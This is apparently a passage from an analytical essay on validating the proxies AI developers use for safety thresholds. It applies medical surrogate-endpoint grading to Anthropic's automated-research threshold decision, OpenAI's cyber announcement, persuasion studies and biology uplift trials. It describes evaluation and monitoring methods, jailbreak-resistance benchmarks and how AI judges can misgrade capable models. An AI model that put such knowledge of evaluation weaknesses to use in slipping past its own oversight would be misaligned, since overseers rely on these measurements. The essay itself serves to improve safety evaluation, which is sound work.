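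- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how the researchers ran the studies.
- **Imprecision:** too little data to pin down the result.
- **Inconsistency:** studies that disagree with each other.
- **Indirectness:** studies of different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- **Publication bias:** missing studies, usually because their results were disappointing.

Reviewers can also raise the rating, for instance when an observational study finds a very large effect. This approach is common. *Rating the quality of a body of evidence* (2018) reviewed rating systems and found 12 that considered study design, eight of which started from a hierarchy and then adjusted for other features.

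Indirectness is the most relevant of the five because a surrogate is by definition a different outcome from the one that matters. Bujkiewicz and colleagues note that evidence from surrogates is typically rated one step lower for this reason. Suppose a randomised trial had shown, before CAST, that encainide suppresses extra heartbeats. The trial would have been strong evidence about heartbeats but much weaker evidence about deaths. Somebody who asked only whether there was a randomised trial would have missed the difference.

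The melanoma surrogate shows how much the adjustments can matter. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz put it in their top category, but a reviewer using GRADE's questions would probably mark it down for indirectness, since the trials tested interferon rather than pembrolizumab. The reviewer could also mark it down for imprecision, because the association depended heavily on one small trial. NICE might still have been right to accept the surrogate, but the top grade overstates how much was known about it.

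GRADE relies on judgement, which makes its ratings harder for outsiders to check. Two reviewers can agree that a study was randomised and still disagree about whether interferon is similar enough to pembrolizumab. Anyone designing a grading scheme therefore has to give up some simplicity or some accuracy. Publishing the reason for each adjustment would at least let readers see where they disagree.

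### Attaching a consequence to the grade

Wheaton and Bujkiewicz sorted the surrogates into four categories after NICE had made its decisions. The committees never saw these categories, so we cannot learn from the counts how a committee would react to a drug marked "no evidence". The counts show that outsiders can find the gaps if an agency publishes its papers, although some of the figures were redacted.

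Germany goes further than NICE by giving validation a formal role. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, a 2025 review on kidney disease, explains that companies there may present results on an unvalidated surrogate, but the decision-making body does not treat them as proof of added benefit unless a surrogate threshold effect supports them. In Ciani and colleagues' sample, IQWiG did not explicitly accept any surrogate. Germany still makes exceptions, and bosutinib was accepted there too, as a drug for a rare disease.

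NICE lets its committees decide how much weight to give the evidence for a surrogate, and they have approved drugs whose surrogates had no support. They may have had good reasons, such as a low price or a lack of other treatments. Little in NICE's record suggests that AI developers who published grades on the same terms would decide differently.

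## What evidence do AI developers cite for their thresholds today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds largely in words and leave the choice of tests for later, so their frameworks are a poor place to find safety proxies to grade. A developer could defend a proxy by citing a study that validates it, appeal to expert judgement, or offer no defence. In two prominent threshold decisions of 2026, OpenAI's on cyberattacks and Anthropic's on AI research, the companies cited internal data and judgement.

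### Biology: thresholds without a fixed test

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage.

The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. It compares the team's chances with what they would be if the best AI models available were those of 2023.

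No single test score could settle whether a model meets that description, because the answer also depends on what such a team could do without the model and whether the missing specialist was what held it back. Anthropic sets no score and writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide the matter. It promises to set out its evidence in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. Because the policy doesn't commit to a biology proxy, it gives no reason to trust one.

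OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which includes the threshold about helping novices with known biological threats, leaves a similar gap. It sets two levels, High for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for one that could open up unprecedented routes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time of the update, points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations. Readers have to look for them in system cards, the documents OpenAI publishes about individual models, and the critique calls the evaluations there "a mixed bag".

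Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a two-stage process in which early-warning evaluations are followed by a "holistic" assessment that ends in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

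These frameworks describe the feared ability, and developers run tests, but the frameworks lack a measurement model, meaning a stated account of how a test result depends on the thing one wants to know. For biology, this would describe how a virology score relates to a novice's chance of completing each step towards a weapon, and what else affects that chance. Google DeepMind's proposed mapping from capability levels to test scores comes closest, but it also needs a justification.

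Writing down a measurement model would show which step people disagree about, even if its numbers were only guesses, as a developer could object. The experts in the malware pilot could not agree even about a single step of one attack. When a developer states a threshold in words and chooses the test later, a critic can't tell whether the developer has misread the test or misjudged what the test means for an attacker.

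### Cyber: when a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

Anthropic's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a proxy for cyber risk would have no threshold to inform. Anthropic notes that it handles some other concerns through separate policies, which may cover cyber misuse.

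In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capabilities. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), internal evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances in hacking and autonomous coding. These results and expert assessments led the company to conclude, the night before the announcement, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

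This is an appeal to test results and expert judgement. A developer may have only a few days to decide, and a study of whether the tests predict real attacks would take far longer. OpenAI can say that it cannot rule out a capability simply because its tests fail to reassure it. A weak proxy may be good enough for that claim, since the likely mistake is to add unnecessary safeguards.

A developer needs a much better proxy to conclude that a model is below a threshold than to conclude that it has crossed one. If the tests miss the relevant skill, or the testers fail to elicit it, the developer deploys the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. Grading the evidence would therefore be most useful when a company announces that its model has crossed no threshold.

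### AI research: a threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more precise. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. In the second, AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. That case has three parts:

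1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models.
2. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
3. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

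Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which multiplies effective resources by 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would multiply them by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate would require an 81-fold increase in one year.

Anthropic also says this rate is worth watching because faster AI research could make all the other threats in its table develop very quickly. That is a mechanism whose steps other people can examine, comparable to the biological plausibility at NICE's level 3. The company says it concentrates on AI research instead of robotics, energy or weapons development for a more practical reason, that progress in AI research is easier to assess. As with medical surrogates, being easier to assess doesn't make a measurement a good predictor.

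### Surveys and lines of code

Before 2026, nobody had much practice at measuring whether AI was speeding up AI research, and some of the first attempts were weak. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In addition, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate the work.

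Much of the other evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration alongside the survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises more basic questions about a staff survey on productivity: what exactly did Anthropic ask, and how long did people spend answering? Redwood suggests that Anthropic either explain how seriously it takes such surveys or stop including them.

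Counting code avoids the problem of self-report. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean they did eight times as much research. But Kwa calculated that if each line was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. The assumption about quality is hard to defend without further evidence, because a coding agent might write longer programs.

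Even if Kwa is right, doubling a researcher's output does not meet Anthropic's threshold, which concerns the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out the difference between the two. Cotra also works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

In Anthropic's example, if computing power still triples in a year, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold of the 81-fold gain. At the old pace of a threefold gain per year, that would take three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), so algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old pace.

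Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their labour is only part of what produces better algorithms. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. The two figures are close, but this is weak support because both are very rough and the second is another self-report.

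### The November 2026 decision

Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to July 15. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

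After reading the private version of the report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" was therefore literally true, but according to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly 2" would have told readers more. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

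The review was part of a larger investigation. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over that period. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

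The main proxy was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast AECI had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

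| Estimate | Speed relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public August report | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR, AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 |

These figures cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed a line at exactly 2. As with the melanoma trials, the result depends heavily on what the analysis includes. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The difference matters because, if the earlier figures were understated, some of the apparent acceleration would come from the low starting point.

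METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be different.

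Anthropic meanwhile kept revising its account in the prospectus for its public share offering, and Zinner compares the versions. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5. On November 10, Anthropic announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and by "what we expect from future models", which it explicitly contrasted with what it had observed from current models.

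One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card's is about a single model, while the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

There is a good argument for letting a company act on expectations, because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind that progress has been done. Anthropic itself described much of its evidence as coming from "lagging indicators". If it waited for a clear trend, it might decide on precautions months after it needed them. But an unpublished forecast gives outsiders little to check, unlike a measurement. In the filing, Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.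 METR could not pass on its forecasts of how future models would score either, because they were among the redacted material.

The decision therefore combines measurement with expert judgement. Internal data support the claim that progress has accelerated. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is a less certain judgement, and the final step is a private forecast. Four days before Anthropic's announcement, Cotra argued from METR's public report, without having seen the redacted evidence, that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. METR acknowledges that the people who had seen that evidence were still very uncertain about how to interpret it.

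Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and attempt ambitious security research. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone, because the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

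### Why developers keep so much back

Anthropic gives four main reasons for redacting a risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The case for secrecy is strongest when the evidence itself is hazardous. For example, a detailed account of how far a model helped someone make a pathogen could help others make one.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason has some force, because helping rivals speed up would increase the risk that the AI research threshold is meant to detect. But withholding the information also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and readers of the redacted report can't tell how much each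 motive influenced the redactions.

Anthropic requires an external review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge the conclusions. The reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company, read the material withheld from the public and assess both the redactions and the reasoning. For models below the threshold, the review is optional unless the trust that oversees Anthropic asks for one. This leaves a gap, because a reviewer might dispute that a model is below the threshold.

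A developer that keeps its results secret could often still say whether it relied on an experiment, a staff survey or a forecast. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

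## What would each rung mean for an AI safety proxy?

Before a developer could publish a grade for each proxy, it would have to know what counts as a randomised trial or an observational study of a benchmark. Medical trials compare treatments, and the AI equivalent of a treatment is a change to the system, such as a newer model, different training or a stronger safeguard. Validating a proxy would mean showing that when such a change alters the proxy, the harm changes with it.

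| Grade | What a developer would have to show | Data that could exist |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Across many changes, the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the outcome, measured in experiments that randomly assign people to versions | Live product experiments, persuasion experiments, uplift trials |
| Observational studies | Worse proxy scores go with more of the harm in real use | Usage logs, misuse reports, incident records |
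| Expert opinion | A written mechanism leading from the score to the harm, or estimates that experts gave under a structured procedure | Risk models, expert surveys with reasons |
| No evidence | Only the claim that the proxy is relevant | The safety framework itself |

### No evidence

A proxy gets the lowest grade if a developer only asserts that it matters. One framework comes close to this. It pairs each threat with "example enabling capabilities", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. For the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill, the examples include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry. The review says the examples appear to be grounded in risk modelling, but criticises the developer for not committing to the indicators it would actually use. To earn a higher grade, the developer would have to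 explain how this knowledge brings someone closer to a weapon and why its test measures that knowledge.

Agreement with other tests gives a developer's test only limited support, because two tests can share a flaw. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Scores on one of them, AgentHarm, correlated at 0.72 with models' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), even after adjusting for general knowledge. But the two tests overlap in what they measure, and neither records whether anybody came to harm.

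Disagreement is more informative, since tests that reliably disagree can't all be measuring the same thing. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation was only 0.25. This was partly because some models refused the manipulative tasks and scored zero for each refusal, so the scores mixed the ability to persuade with the willingness to try. A developer that reported only one of these tests could make its model look harmless or alarming, depending on which test it chose.

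### Expert opinion

The third grade could cover two kinds of support, a stated mechanism and structured expert judgement. Nobody can yet calculate risk directly from a model's capabilities, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on experts to link the two, as the nuclear industry relies on them for some of its estimates.

The procedure for collecting expert judgment matters a good deal. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, each expert gave a best guess for every quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. One ransomware scenario had ten quantities and five levels of benchmark difficulty, so it required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, with reasons. Other people can dispute those reasons, and might one day compare the ranges with real attacks. They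 can do neither if a company writes only that its experts were concerned.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies three criteria to cyber benchmarks: models must not already be close to the maximum score, independent researchers must have replicated the results ("community-validated"), and the test must be relevant to the risk. Its candidate is CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, of which the best model solved about 20%. The paper excludes OpenAI's internal version, partly because GPT-5.5 had already solved 81.8% of a subset. These criteria are sensible, but a benchmark could meet all three without anyone having checked whether higher scores go with more attacks. The case for using it as a proxy would then still rest on plausibility.

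### Observational studies

Cybersecurity already has a proxy fitted to records of past exploitation, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. Every day, it gives each published software flaw a probability of being exploited within the next 30 days. A month later, anyone with the exploitation records can check how good the predictions were. Experts also give flaws severity scores, but *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) notes that these scores are poor predictors of which flaws attackers exploit.

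OpenAI has tried something similar with its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used automated graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they ran the same graders on real traffic. Across three releases, the 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

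OpenAI's older safety test consists of prompts that had caused trouble before. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, this test predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The simulation got 92% of the same cases right. Outsiders could not have known how weak the older test was from its scores alone.

However, the correlation of 0.91 makes the simulation look better than it is. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall, and the simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 types of misbehaviour. It also underestimated one type 21-fold, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. Because Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, anything the graders overlook is missing from both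 figures, so a prediction can look accurate when it isn't. The outcome measured, bad replies, is also still a proxy for harm, though a closer one than a test score.

Misuse reports and incident records are closer to the final outcome but harder to interpret. If developers put the strongest safeguards on the models with the best virology scores, those models might cause the fewest incidents. The virology test would then look useless or even backwards, although it had correctly identified the dangerous models. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication. The sickest patients get the most treatment, which can make the treatment look harmful. Misuse reports also increase with the number of users, even if the model is no more dangerous.

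### Randomised trials

Random assignment deals with these problems. Researchers would randomly assign people to the old or new version of a system, compare their outcomes, and run the proxy on both versions. The label "randomised trial" can still mislead in two ways.

**The label gives a study's design but not its result.** In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what care was needed. They randomly assigned people to use one of three AI models or their usual sources. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than people without them.

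Bean and colleagues then checked two proxies that developers could have used instead of testing with real people. The first was accuracy on matching questions from medical licensing exams, which was largely uncorrelated with how well people did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right. The second replaced the human participants with AI-simulated patients. The simulated patients' results only weakly predicted which care real people chose, and did not predict whether they identified the condition.

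The researchers added these comparisons after registering the trial, which covered only three models and ten scenarios. Still, this is evidence from a randomised trial that exam scores are a poor proxy for safe medical advice. A scheme that recorded only the best study design available would give exam scores the top grade because of this trial, even though its results count against them.

**One trial provides only one data point.** Suppose a new model scores ten points higher on a virology test, and a trial finds that it makes novices 20% more likely to finish a laboratory task. This doesn't establish that a ten-point gain generally predicts a 20% increase, because the next model might also gain ten points and help nobody. A single trial can't show which model is typical. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as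 informative about one specific configuration, rather than about the effects of AI in general.

An uplift trial can therefore be excellent evidence about the model it tests but very weak evidence about a benchmark. A developer that runs such a trial before every release hardly needs the benchmark, but if it wants to rely on the benchmark between trials, it needs trial results from many models.

### When can test scores replace an experiment?

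The most exact account of what the top grade requires comes from product development. Companies that sell AI products often try out a change with an A/B test, a live experiment in which random users get the new version. These experiments are slow, so teams would like to skip them when a change does well enough on an offline test. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when that is safe. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, takes the idea of trial-level surrogacy from medicine and puts each change to a product in the place of a trial. Every change has two effects:

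- **The effect on the test** is how much the change raises or lowers the offline score.
- **The effect on users** is how much it changes the outcome that matters, as a large enough A/B test would measure it.

Schultzberg's example is a customer support agent. In the offline test, another AI model judges whether each reply resolves the customer's problem correctly. The outcome is whether the problem really goes away without a human taking over or the customer getting in touch again within seven days.

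To find out whether improvements in the AI judge's scores predict that more customers will come back, a team needs a record of past changes that shows how each one affected both the scores and customer return. Teams usually validate a test like this by checking that the judge agrees with human raters, but the judge could assess every reply exactly as a person would even if improvements in its scores had nothing to do with whether customers come back.

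Measurement noise makes such a record hard to read, because both effects are estimates. An estimate's reliability is the share of its variation that is real:

reliability = variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of noise)

Noise in either measurement shrinks the R² that a team observes:

observed R² = reliability of test effects × reliability of user effects × true R²

In the example, the true effects on the test have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, so the measured effects have a reliability of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The true effects on users have a variance of only 0.09 and noise adds another 0.09, so the reliability there is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the team will see an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The team might discard a fairly good test because its experiments were too small.

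The remedy is to estimate the noise in each measurement and subtract it. In simulations with 200 past changes, this removed most of the error. It fails if the errors in the two measurements are correlated, for example because the team calculated both from the same conversations. When the correlation was 0.5, a true R² of 0.60 appeared to be 0.98.

Even a good proxy can leave most decisions to experiments. Like the melanoma researchers, Schultzberg calculates a surrogate threshold effect, in this case for a team that accepts at most a 10% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help users. With a true R² of 0.6, the team can release a change without an experiment if the score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points, and drop it if the score falls by at least 3.02. About 14% of changes meet the threshold for release and 6% meet the threshold for being dropped, so the other 80% still need an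 experiment.

These calculations assume that the AI judge is equally accurate on both versions. Suppose it recognises 90% of good replies from the old version but, because of a difference in style, only 87% from the new one. In the example, a real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more test questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

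Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found this kind of error in practice. One judge reversed a nine-point difference between two customer service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the reference score ignored. On coding tasks, judges wrongly accepted more failed solutions from more capable agents. That is a bad sign for safety tests that use AI judges, because developers most need to assess the most capable models correctly.

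### A test on 183 real changes

Schultzberg also tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. An AI model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how many readers clicked.

Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, so noise alone could not explain the weak link. After correction for noise, R² was 0.023. Under the rule, a headline could be released without an experiment only if its rating rose by 134 points. That is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to a live experiment.

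The weak link is unsurprising, because the AI rated how informative the headlines were and people click for other reasons. It doesn't mean that AI tests are generally useless. The same mismatch could easily occur in AI safety, where a developer may measure a model's knowledge when the harm depends on what people manage to do with the model. The example also shows how a decision rule can handle a bad proxy by requiring better evidence instead of approving the change.

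A strong correlation can also be misleading. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes where the test doesn't predict the effect on users within either group, then combines them and gets an R² of 0.81. The correlation appears because one group has larger average effects on both the test and users, as model upgrades might compared with prompt edits. Schultzberg calls validating a benchmark across very different models the extreme case of this mistake. A benchmark that separates a 2023 model from a 2026 model may not help developers choose between two candidates for next month's release.

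### Which harms could reach the top grade?

A proxy can meaningfully earn the top grade if researchers can measure the outcome often, ethically run experiments on it, and repeat them for many models or changes. Bad medical advice meets these conditions, at least with made-up patients, and so might insecure code written with an AI assistant. Kaur similarly concludes from the statistics of testing that existing public benchmarks could already be large enough to support claims about frequent harms.

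Political persuasion is the best-studied case. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, many of whom talked to one of 19 AI models that tried to change their minds. The researchers measured each model's effect and compared it with a simple proxy, the computing power used to train the model. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power went with an extra 1.59 percentage points of persuasion.

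The link was about as strong, at 1.83 points, for models that the researchers had all fine-tuned in the same way. But for models that companies had fine-tuned, it was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, shifted opinions by 8.62 and 11.76 points. Computing power therefore looks like a reasonable proxy in the pooled data but an unreliable one for the models people use.

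*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) adds randomised results for seven newer models and 19,145 people. In the first experiment, a conversation with an AI raised support for an immigration policy by 19 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, while a human campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. The ranking of the models was mostly the same on a second issue. Researchers could run models like these through the nine automated tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues used, and see which, if any, predict the effect on people. That would be a proper validation study, and most of the methods for it already exist.

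It would still stop short of the final outcome, because a changed survey answer only stands in for a changed vote. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) gets somewhat closer by giving participants' decisions real-world stakes, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. It also examines whether people's decisions are associated with the manipulative cues in a model's messages.

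Developers set many of their thresholds for biological attacks and major cyberattacks, which fail all three conditions. For these harms, randomised trials can measure uplift at most.

### How would one validate a test of harmful uplift?

Uplift trials use harmless tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues propose a programme for checking that the results carry over to dangerous ones:

1. Rate every task on 18 features, such as the expertise and tools it requires, and calculate how similar any two tasks are.
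2. Pair proxy tasks with target tasks, and measure uplift on both.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two uplifts across all the pairs.
4. Estimate how the chance that a proxy is valid depends on its similarity to the target.

The fourth step is meant for tasks too dangerous to run. Researchers would validate proxies on targets safe enough to test, then use similarity to extend the results to the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the proxy task is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target task is planning how to acquire biological materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. With a similarity of 0.78, their formula gives the proxy an 88% chance of being valid. But they chose the formula's constants purely for illustration, and the same constants would give a proxy with zero similarity a 68% chance. Estimating real constants would require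 data from many pairs of tasks.

The standard for a valid proxy also needs settling. The proposal's main text suggests an R² above 0.25 (a correlation above 0.5), but its appendix recommends a correlation of 0.25 (an R² of about 0.06). Both are far below the German cut-off of 0.85 for medical surrogates. In Schultzberg's example, even with an R² of 0.3, only about 3% of decisions could be made without an experiment.

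Each trial would have to be much larger than most past ones. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold one. Of the nine public evaluations they list, only five report how many people took part, and two of those had ten or fewer people per group. The published figures also look noisy. The list gives Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet an uplift of 2.1, from its system card, and 1.5 in a later evaluation of the same kind of task. With that much noise, even a good proxy would appear to have a low R².

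Researchers also disagree about how much proof to require. The guidelines for AI evaluation trials set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, to avoid false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues use the conventional 0.05 and advise against heavy corrections for testing many hypotheses, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. Their reasoning is more convincing for decisions about releasing a model, but the stricter level has more appeal for validating a proxy, where the worse error is trusting one that doesn't work.

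Vaccaro and colleagues hope eventually to predict uplift from ordinary benchmarks, using a regression fitted to past trials, because a large human study can take months and new models come out faster than that. Their list contains uplift ratios from only five evaluations, on several different tasks, which is far too few to fit a regression. Developers would have to run the same tasks on many models, probably including old and weak ones to get a wide enough range of scores. They would then have to check that the relationship also holds among the newest models, because comparing very different models can show a trend even where no useful relationship exists.

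## What happened when proxies were tested against something closer to harm?

By the middle of 2025, biology benchmarks were no longer reassuring. Companies had been able to point to models doing worse than experts, according to an essay for METR by a researcher who co-authored a later laboratory trial. Then OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. If those scores were a good proxy for danger, people using the models should have become noticeably better at biology. Several groups have now tested this, and the results depend a lot on whether people work at a laboratory bench or at a computer.

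### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory test is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the research non-profit Active Site. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in summer 2025, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

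Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Three of the five tasks formed the core of a process modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks.

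AI users had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it (P = 0.059), and AI users succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Those steps are not independent, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so the count is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be.

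Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. On the cell-growing task, heavier users of AI did not do significantly better than lighter users.

### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. With numbers this small, one or two lucky participants can change the result, as Active Site points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

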